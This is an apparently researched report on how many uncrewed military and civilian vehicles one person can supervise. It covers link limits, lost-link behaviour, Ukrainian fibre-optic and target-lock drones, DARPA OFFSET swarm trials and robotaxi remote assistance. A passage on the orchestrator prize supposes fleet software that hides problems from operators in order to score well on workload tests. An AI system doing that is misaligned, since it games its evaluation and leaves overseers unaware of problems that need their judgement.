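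Suppose twenty vehicles each stream video at 2 megabits a second. Together they need 40 megabits a second, nearly four times the secure rate of 2005. If each vehicle instead sends video only when it asks for help, with four requests an hour and a 30-second clip for each, it transmits video for two minutes an hour. The fleet's average then falls to 40 / 30, or about 1.3 megabits a second.

A link with exactly that capacity would be too small because requests may arrive at the same time. If the vehicles ask for help independently, three or more clips overlap only about 3% of the time, so a link of 4 megabits a second would nearly always be enough. But a sandstorm could stop all twenty vehicles at once. Their clips would total 1,200 megabits, which would take five minutes to send at 4 megabits a second and fifteen minutes on the link built for the average.

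The operator also has to watch the clips. All 80 take up 40 minutes of each hour, which leaves her 20 minutes for decisions, or 15 seconds each. Even with a perfect link, one person could hardly supervise these twenty vehicles.

The operator also lacks context, because a clip may show men climbing into a truck but not the stretchers they loaded ten minutes earlier. The vehicle can store its full recording and send more when she asks, but each extra minute of video uses as much of the link's capacity as two more clips.

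### Delay

A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from a vehicle to the ground through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up. The operator's reply takes just as long, so even an instant reaction reaches the vehicle at least half a second after the event. An aircraft tipped over by a gust may need correcting sooner than that. Draper and colleagues therefore thought that manual control of the innermost control loops might be impossible over a slow link. The delay also helps explain why the Air Force used to send crews abroad to land its Reapers.

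When the delay exceeds a few hundred milliseconds, operators who steer by hand adopt what Hooey and colleagues call a move-and-wait strategy. They make a small movement, wait to see its effect, and make another. This is slow but workable with a ground robot that can stand still between movements, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying while its operator waits.

Designers can give the operator a display that shows a "phantom" vehicle where the real one should be by now. This requires an accurate model of how the vehicle moves, which engineers often don't have for rough ground. Designers can also let the operator drive on easy ground and have onboard software override her near a hazard.

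Delay matters much less for the outer loops. If an operator has five minutes to judge a strike, a five-second delay is trivial. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, so the same delay would have taken up a third of their time.

### Reliability and detection

Starlink advertises an average uptime above 99.9%, according to Futurism. That still allows almost nine hours of outages a year. The outages are also worse for a fleet than the average suggests, because every vehicle on the same network can lose contact at once. Two dozen boats with separate links that each failed 0.1% of the time would practically never all lose contact together.

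Adding vehicles can make a link less reliable. The Navy had trouble with Starlink in another boat test in April 2025, and a report on the test cited "limitations under multiple-vehicle load". A wide span of control may therefore overload the link before it overloads the operator. A poor link also gives the operator more work, because she must monitor the signal and prepare to lose it.

Even a fast and dependable radio link can be dangerous, because an enemy can use the signal to find the transmitter. Two receivers in different places each measure the signal's direction, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. An enemy can track live video for as long as it is being sent, while a short burst may end before anyone has located its source. If a vehicle only listens, its commander can still send it orders but cannot tell whether they arrived.

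### What a vehicle does when it loses contact

Onboard software first has to detect that the link is lost. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in a minute, so waiting too long to react can take it far into danger. If it reacts after only two seconds, every brief dropout interrupts the mission. Once the software has detected the loss, the aircraft can follow one of several instructions, each with its own risk.

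- **Continue.** The vehicle carries on with its plan, so jamming alone does not stop the mission. But the plan may be out of date, and nobody can correct a mistake. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.
- **Loiter.** The vehicle circles or stops and waits for the link to return. This suits a short outage. In a long one, an aircraft runs low on fuel and makes an easy target, and if it waits within range of a jammer it may never regain contact.
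- **Return.** The vehicle goes home, which may save it but abandons its task, such as guarding a convoy. Its route may cross airspace that controllers have closed since take-off. If the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, it may not find its way.
- **Land.** An aircraft comes down before its fuel runs out. It cannot ask anyone whether the ground below is clear, and the enemy may capture it.
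- **Hand over.** Another vehicle that still has contact takes on the task. The silent vehicle cannot confirm that it has stopped, so both may do the job, or each may leave it to the other.

Handing a vehicle to another control station requires a station within reach and compatible equipment. In the early 2000s, the National Research Council found four versions of one standard data link, and no two manufacturers had shown that theirs worked together.

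Designers can combine these instructions. For example, an aircraft might circle for ten minutes, then fly home, and land earlier if it runs short of fuel. The best sequence changes during the flight, so the operator has to keep checking that the chosen one still makes sense. Checking ten vehicles twice an hour, at one minute per check, takes 20 minutes of every hour. Hooey and colleagues suggest displays that show where a vehicle would go if the link failed now, which might shorten each check.

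### Lost link and the three views

If the link fails, a drone that needs human approval before each consequential action cannot get it, even if the target is about to attack friendly troops. A veto cannot reach the drone either, so a designer who wants to preserve the operator's veto has to make the drone hold its fire when it loses contact, which in effect turns the veto into a requirement for consent. Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits either break off or ask its operator, but without a link it can only break off.

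When the link fails, a robot that relies on help requests has to fall back on its own judgement. In the earlier rule for asking, a is the chance that an answer arrives in time. For the robot in the tall grass with a short wait, asking is worthwhile only if a is above 0.5. A robot should therefore ask less often when its link is failing, provided it can detect the failure. If its question gets through but no reply arrives, it can't tell whether the operator is busy, out of contact or still thinking.

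When one operator supervises many vehicles, a link failure leaves them all without help and can create a backlog that remains after the link returns. In the queue example, a vehicle runs for ten minutes on average before it needs two minutes of help. If six are running when a 20-minute outage begins, on average fewer than one will still be running when it ends. The operator then needs about ten minutes to restart the other five. With twelve vehicles, she would need about 20 minutes, whereas twelve operators with one vehicle each could start helping all the stopped vehicles as soon as the link returned.

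### Cable and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Jamming has made lost link an everyday problem in the war in Ukraine, where drones often lose contact with their operators just before they reach a target. Designers have responded with a link that is much harder to jam and with drones that can finish an attack without a link.

The better link is a fibre-optic cable, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds behind the drone as it flies. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. The cable carries a clear picture over more than 30 kilometres, and radio jamming does not affect it. Ukraine soon built its own versions. By September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones its National Guard used, up from about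 20%, as Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026).

Cable also makes drones and their operators harder to detect. In NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, calls Russia's cable-controlled Molniya drones hard to detect. In 24 Канал's *Они очень маленькие*, a Ukrainian commander says their operators are harder to find because they don't need high ground for a signal. These are the impressions of people fighting the war, and neither article reports measurements.

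A cable can still fail, because soldiers can cut it. The price of good fibre has also risen, from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which cites the Financial Times. The cable for one drone with a range of 30 kilometres can cost almost $1,000, so some manufacturers are turning to wireless control and to Starlink terminals that cost about $300. These links can drop out. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say*, reported on a Starlink outage in October 2026.

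A fiber-optic cable keeps a person in control until the last moment, so she can still steer the drone away if a bus pulls up beside the target. But it doesn't increase her span of control, because flying the drone by hand takes all her attention. She may also have more equipment to carry, since operators often need three to five incompatible ground stations, as Verzun explained in *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line* (2026). In April 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that troops would test a standard station.

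With onboard guidance, the operator marks a target on the camera picture, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the link fails. Russia and Ukraine have both paid more attention since at least mid-2023 to drones that memorise a picture of a target and follow it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone operator, describes this "target lock" in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which summarises a Business Insider interview. He says it helps even without jamming, because a steep dive can break one drone's connection to Starlink.

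CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that onboard navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that a target that used to need eight or nine drones may need only one or two. The study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and it counts a strike as accurate if it lands within a "reasonable radius". The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but drones that no longer need a link would plausibly reach their targets more often.

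How much human control this gives up depends on how long the drone flies alone. CSIS says drones can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 72 seconds, so the operator's decision is just over a minute old when it strikes. On the 200-kilometre flight that worried the expert in UNN, the decision would be two hours old. Ukraine says some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases went beyond target lock by following a planned route after losing their signal and activating their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases in advance. An air base suits this method better than a busy road because a parked bomber is a distinctive target and rarely has civilians around it.

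### Vehicles under water

Underwater vehicles have even more trouble staying in contact, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Designers can again use a cable. Remotely operated vehicles, many of them on tethers, inspect ships, ports and deep-water oil rigs while a person steers with a joystick. Hooey and colleagues distinguish them from more autonomous vehicles, which do jobs such as dealing with mines and studying the ocean. A tether would limit the range of these more autonomous vehicles and could snag.

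Without a cable, a submerged vehicle can send messages by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a question from 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive and the answer takes another ten. That is too slow for steering around a rock. The link also carries little data. At 5 kilobits a second, one 30-second clip from the earlier calculation takes three hours and 20 minutes to send, while a 50-kilobyte picture takes 80 seconds. An enemy with underwater microphones may also hear the transmission.

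The vehicle can also surface and use radio. Rising from 300 metres at half a metre a second takes ten minutes, as does going back down, and the vehicle may be visible while it is at the surface. It should therefore handle small problems itself and save less urgent questions for the next time it has to surface. A person can approve its route and limits before it dives but can hardly supervise each step.

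### Robots that form a chain to the operator

Robots in caves and tunnels have a similar problem because rock blocks their radios. Some can solve it by moving. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for robots that can communicate only at close range but may need a person to look at an object, drive through a narrow gap or open a door.

While the robots explore, they meet in pairs at times and places set at their previous meeting. They merge their maps and pass on news, including requests for help. One robot regularly returns to the operator as a messenger. When it brings a request for help, software finds the shortest known path to the robot in trouble and marks relay points along it, spaced as far apart as the radios allow. The software then assigns a robot to each point so that the last robot arrives as early as possible. The finished chain carries live video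 to the operator and commands back, while the other robots keep exploring.

The researchers tested the method with eight simulated robots in a 65 by 57 metre cave. Robots could communicate only when they were within 5 metres of each other and had a direct line of sight. The robots ran into five problems that needed a person's help.

| Method | Requests completed | Total time | Average time from finding a problem to solving it |
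|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 1,571 s | 304 s |
| Explore first, help afterwards | 100% | 1,647 s | 894 s |
| Operator goes to each problem, with no chain | 100% | 3,105 s | 424 s |
| Robots must resume exploring between requests | 100% | 2,792 s | 426 s |
| Operator stays in one place | 60% | Not completed | – |

The operator had to move because eight robots at 5-metre intervals reach at most 40 metres. The comparison with an operator who goes to each problem is less convincing, since the simulated person walked at only 0.3 metres a second, about a quarter of normal walking speed. A faster walker might have done about as well as the chain, although walking into a dangerous cave defeats the purpose of sending robots.

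Zhang and colleagues also tried the method with three real robots in an office. The operator moved closer so that three robots could form the chain, then used the live video to inspect one room and push open the door of another. The test shows that the chain can carry remote control, but it did not include jamming.

Even with the full method, a robot in the cave waited an average of five minutes for its problem to be solved, which is too long for a vehicle under fire. The chain also breaks if any one connection fails. If each of eight connections works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 92% of the time. While the chain is in place, up to seven robots do nothing except pass on messages for the eighth, so one help request can take most of the fleet away from its work.

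## The ratios reached in trials, in war and in civilian service

The fleet in the cave simulation had eight robots per operator, but that ratio is a poor guide to how much work the fleet did, since most of the robots could end up as relays. The much larger ratios that armies and companies announce have the same problem. To judge one, a reader needs to know what the person did, what the vehicles did alone, who else was helping, how often people had to intervene, and whether anyone independent checked the claim.

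### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-documented large fleets come from OFFSET, a DARPA programme in which two teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on military training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, using data from the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

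The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with a symbol for each robot. To inspect a building, the commander selected it and asked for a survey, and software chose the vehicles. According to Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, a survey took five drones, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each planned its own route and flew home when it had finished or its battery ran low. The team had written much of the mission in advance, so one signal from the commander could send out dozens of vehicles. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

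The robots had an easier job than scouts in a real town, because their cameras only had to read printed square markers, similar to QR codes, that stood for enemy fighters, bombs and clues. The commander did not watch live video, because earlier exercises had shown that the pictures were poor and the robots were often out of contact. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more recognition errors might give the commander more work.

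The figure of 100 also includes simulated robots. On the main days of data collection, a single commander had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, and directed both in the same way. The simulated vehicles were easier to look after because they never blocked one another's paths or fell from the air.

Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reported that one person had directed 130 robots at Fort Campbell. Adams and colleagues list no session in which a single commander had that many physical vehicles. The largest physical fleet they list, with 140 vehicles, had two commanders, who also had 50 simulated vehicles and deployed 110 of the combined 190.

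### How often the commanders were overloaded

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. It combined estimates of mental, physical, speech, hearing and visual work into a single score, and counted 60 or more as overload.

| Session | Vehicles available | Estimates | Overloaded |
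|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve measured sessions | Varied | 12,181 | 3.1% |
| Visitors' day, first 35 minutes | 91 physical | 432 | 16.2% |
| Visitors' day, remainder | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 1,216 | 4.7% |
| Next day, with high winds and network failures | Up to 81 physical, up to 125 simulated | 1,250 | 6.1% |
| Two commanders, only one of them measured | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 1,046 | 0% |

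Over the whole exercise, the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give this as 3.2%, but their counts come to 3.1%, and IEEE Spectrum reported it as 3%. The average includes four sessions that the team held in a hotel conference room because of rain, with no physical vehicles.

The opening of the visitors' day gives a better picture of a busy mission. The team wanted to impress its guests by launching every vehicle at once and keeping as many moving as possible. Large launches cause traffic jams because each drone has to find a path around the others, and its satellite position can be wrong by up to 5 metres. The commander would normally have let the vehicles sort this out, but that day began issuing new orders within minutes. Overload was five times as common as the exercise average.

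It also came in long stretches, one lasting 3 minutes 35 seconds and another the next day lasting 4 minutes 15 seconds. An operator with 15 seconds to veto a missile launch, as the Patriot crews had, could miss many such decisions in a stretch that long.

The estimates are rough. The commander's job depended heavily on looking at the display, and one of the two commanders named visual work as the largest part of the load. But the researchers could not fit an eye tracker to the headset, so for visual load they used an average value from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The score would therefore not have risen even if the display showed far more than the commander could take in. The noise meter also kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values in a typical range.

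Other errors made the software overestimate workload. Stress raises the heart rate, so the software sometimes classified a commander who was barely moving as physically overloaded. The commanders' own ratings, which they gave about every ten minutes, were usually lower than the software's. The true share of overload could therefore be above or below 3%.

Both commanders had also helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so soldiers with a few weeks of training would probably find the work harder. The study measured workload rather than mistakes, so it does not show how many markers the commanders overlooked or whether they gave worse orders when overloaded.

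### What failed, and who else was there

On the day after the visitors left, the radio network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half. Each restart of the network meant restarting every vehicle. The commander's display crashed. Later, just after a launch in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, it stopped receiving the vehicles' positions. Some of the older drones began to fall. Team members urged the commander to bring the others back, but the commander could not give orders until the data returned.

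In another session, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The team sent out vehicles anyway, which was tolerable on a closed range with safety staff watching.

The commanders found it hardest to choose vehicles one by one, which they had to do whenever they could not trust the software to choose for them. In one session the software treated real and simulated drones as interchangeable, so a commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone next to people working in the launch area. One commander said that such work left no attention for anything else. The high ratio therefore depended on the automatic choice of vehicles, and the commander could not keep up the same pace without it.

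The commander also had help. Some people changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, others watched for danger in the town, and someone set up the software that passed on the orders. Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but another team member was responsible for choosing the plan and the tasks, and told the commander which to start.

The other team, from Northrop Grumman, reported an even higher ratio in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, which claims that one operator controlled 174 vehicles at once at the same exercise. The operator drew areas and routes on a map, and needed only nine orders to send out every available vehicle at the start of one mission. But a separate commander watched the situation and decided what to do next. The team also had an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health, a field operations officer, eight or nine field staff and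 a network engineer.

That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 12 or 13 vehicles per person. This is still a high ratio, but a commander who planned on one person for all 174 would be about a dozen people short.

The vehicles also did a narrower job than the organisers had intended. The exercise had four phases, from scouting the town to seizing parts of it. Northrop Grumman's ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the scouting. When the robots failed, they sometimes stood idle because the operator had no useful orders to give. The scouting went well, and in one run a swarm of 100 found about 600 markers in 20 minutes. The team did not measure the operator's workload but wanted to do a full user study in simulation later.

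Both accounts come from the people who built the systems. DARPA and a Navy laboratory ran the exercise and recorded the markers the robots found, which partly checks the scouting results. Nobody outside the teams appears to have repeated the workload measurements.

### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with them, but the ratios publicly demonstrated so far are small. In 2025 the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced a training exercise in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each directed two XQ-58A Valkyries. Later that year an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct one MQ-20 Avenger.

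These flights showed that a pilot could send orders from a cockpit and that the uncrewed aircraft would carry them out. They did not measure how many aircraft a pilot can direct in combat. To make that clear, the Air Force would have to publish how much the uncrewed aircraft distracted pilots from flying and fighting, and how often pilots had to correct the aircraft.

A fighter pilot has much less attention to spare than the OFFSET commanders, who had no aircraft of their own to fly. Suppose flying and watching for threats takes 80% of a pilot's time. A single vehicle from the earlier queue example, which takes a sixth of one person's time, would use most of the remaining 20%. Uncrewed wingmen would have to be far more independent than that before one pilot could direct several in a fight.

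### A prize for one operator and a mixed fleet

OFFSET's two teams each built their own control software for vehicles they had chosen. The Pentagon now wants software that can direct almost any unmanned vehicle, and on 13 January 2026 it opened a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with awards of up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet. The commander should be able to state the desired effect, limits, timing and priorities in ordinary language, without clicking through menus. The software must also keep the commander informed of what the fleet is doing and why.

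The competition is a series of short rounds of increasing difficulty. Companies could enter only before the first round, and any that fails a round is eliminated. Those that do well can move straight to contracts for equipping the forces. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators test the entries live and consider whether they reduce the operator's workload and how many kinds of vehicle they can integrate.

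The department announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The department will publish the results only after the competition ends, so there is no public evidence yet of how many vehicles one person has directed with any of the entries. Neither announcement includes a target number.

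Ordinary language could make giving an order much faster, but it will help less with other parts of an interaction, such as working out what has gone wrong. It can also be ambiguous. If a commander tells a mixed fleet to "keep the bridge clear until the convoy has crossed", the software has to determine whether to report vehicles on the bridge, block them or attack them. Asking her takes time, and guessing could be disastrous.

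The choice of tests will also matter, because software that hides problems from operators will score well on workload, at least until a hidden problem requires their attention. If the department publishes only the winners' workload scores, readers will not be able to tell whether operators did less because the fleet needed less help or because they noticed fewer problems. The number of errors that operators caught and missed would help distinguish the two.

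### Small swarms in Ukraine and a large claim from China

The groups used in combat have so far been much smaller. Some Ukrainian units use software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer to let one operator control a scout drone and two bombers. People choose the area to attack, the scout finds a route, and the drones coordinate when to drop their bombs.

An officer whose unit used the software told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that such a mission took three people: a planner, an operator and a navigator. Without it, he said, the unit would have needed nine. With three drones under one operator, the unit flew one drone per person, compared with one for every three people without the software. Tripling each soldier's output is valuable to an army short of soldiers, but these figures come from one unit's account.

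Swarmer also said it had tested its software with up to 25 drones. A manufacturer's own test may show that the drones can coordinate without colliding, but it does not establish that one person could direct 25 of them under fire, with some jammed and others shot down.

Many drones still need several people each. One person flies the drone, another may follow the map or watch the target through a second drone, and others fit the explosive, prepare the batteries or drive the team to its position. Onboard guidance can take over the last part of the flight, but people still have to do all the work before take-off, so better autonomy in the air will not replace the crew members who work on the ground.

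Chinese state media claim that one command vehicle can control 96 drones, but no independent test has confirmed this. The vehicle may hold several operators, and if four shared the work, each would have 24 drones. The ratio would also be less significant if the drones only followed preloaded routes instead of taking on different tasks. In a drone light show, one pilot may be responsible for thousands of aircraft, because each follows a fixed path and nobody has to make decisions during the flight.

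### One pilot and four delivery or police drones

Civilian operators need a regulator's approval to raise the ratio. Under the ordinary American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, a pilot may fly only one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive this rule, and it has approved operations in which one pilot flies four drones.

Such an approval is better evidence than a press release because the operator has had to explain to the regulator how it will keep the flights safe. But it applies only to that operator, with its own aircraft and procedures. It also sets a legal maximum, and a pilot allowed to fly four drones at once may usually have one or two in the air. The regulator's main concern is that the drones don't hit other aircraft or people on the ground, so it has no reason to ask whether the pilot could also judge four possible targets.

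### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxis are the largest working example of vehicles that drive themselves and ask for help. When a car is unsure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who might tell it that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle. The car still steers itself, as in Fong's collaborative control.

In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cars were on the road at once and how often they asked for help.

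Cruise, a rival that General Motors later closed, gave more figures in November 2023, after California had suspended its driverless permits. It said that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2–4% of the time. An assistant with 15 cars that each needed help 2% of the time would be busy 30% of the time. With 20 cars at 4%, the assistant would be busy 80% of the time, which is above the 70% at which several studies found that people's performance suffers.

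The New York Times reported in the same month that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each car. Both ratios can be right, because the first counts only the people who answered the cars' requests for help and the second covers a much wider staff. A group of 20 cars might have had one assistant and about 30 workers in all. A general who planned from the first ratio alone would badly underestimate the staff such a fleet needs.

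An average also doesn't show what happens when every vehicle has the same problem at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars blocked streets while they waited.

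### What carries over to war

Armies can copy much of how robotaxi companies organise this work. A military fleet could let each vehicle control its own motion, reserve human assistants for questions the vehicle cannot answer, and let any free assistant take the next request. It could also record every request, how long the vehicle waited and what happened afterwards. It would need a plan for a surge like the one in San Francisco.

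The robotaxi ratios apply much less well to military vehicles. Robotaxis drive on roads that the company has mapped in detail and its cars may cross hundreds of times a day. An army often has to send vehicles to places it has never seen, where shelling may have destroyed the road since the last satellite picture.

A robotaxi can also stop when it is unsure and usually wait a minute for an answer, though this may annoy other drivers and occasionally block an ambulance. A ground robot that stops in view of the enemy becomes a target, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop at all. A military operator therefore needs more spare time than a robotaxi assistant and can handle fewer vehicles, even if each asks for help equally often.

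The largest difference between war and civilian service is that military robots face an enemy who may jam their links and shoot at them. An enemy can also create help requests deliberately. Suppose an operator needs two minutes for each request and normally gets eighteen an hour, which takes 36 minutes. If the enemy puts out a dozen cheap decoys that the robots cannot identify, she gets thirty requests and has no time left. The enemy could then send a real vehicle past while she is examining a decoy.

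Wrong answers may also be harder to notice in war than in civilian service. If a robotaxi assistant sends a car down a closed street, the car will probably meet a barrier, whereas a strike on a farm truck that a military operator mistook for a missile carrier destroys much of the evidence of the mistake.

### The data that would make ratios comparable

Most of the claims give the number of vehicles and the number of operators. Six further kinds of information would allow a fair comparison:

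- how many physical vehicles were doing useful work at the same time, separately from those that were simulated, waiting or broken;
- the working hours of everyone involved, including commanders, maintenance crews, battery changers and safety staff;
- how often the vehicles asked for help and how often people stepped in unasked, per vehicle and hour, with the time each intervention took;
- how long requests waited, including the slowest 5%, and what happened to the vehicles in the meantime;
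- what the fleet achieved and what it got wrong, including missed targets, wrong targets and lost vehicles;
- the conditions, such as weather, terrain, jamming and link failures, and the results of sessions that went badly.

Military organisations have reasons to keep some of this secret, since it would help an enemy to know how many decoys would overwhelm an operator. They could still publish results from training sites, as the OFFSET teams did, or let an independent body inspect the logs and report on them. Robotaxi companies treat their request rates as commercial secrets, but a regulator could require them all to report the same figures under the same definitions.

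A good summary figure would be the hours of useful work that vehicles do per hour of human work. Suppose one team has 20 drones, of which 12 are working at any time, with one operator and nine support staff. Another has six drones, of which five are working, with one operator and one mechanic. The first team can report 20 drones per operator and the second only six, but the first gets 1.2 hours of drone work per hour of human work, compared with 2.5 for the second.
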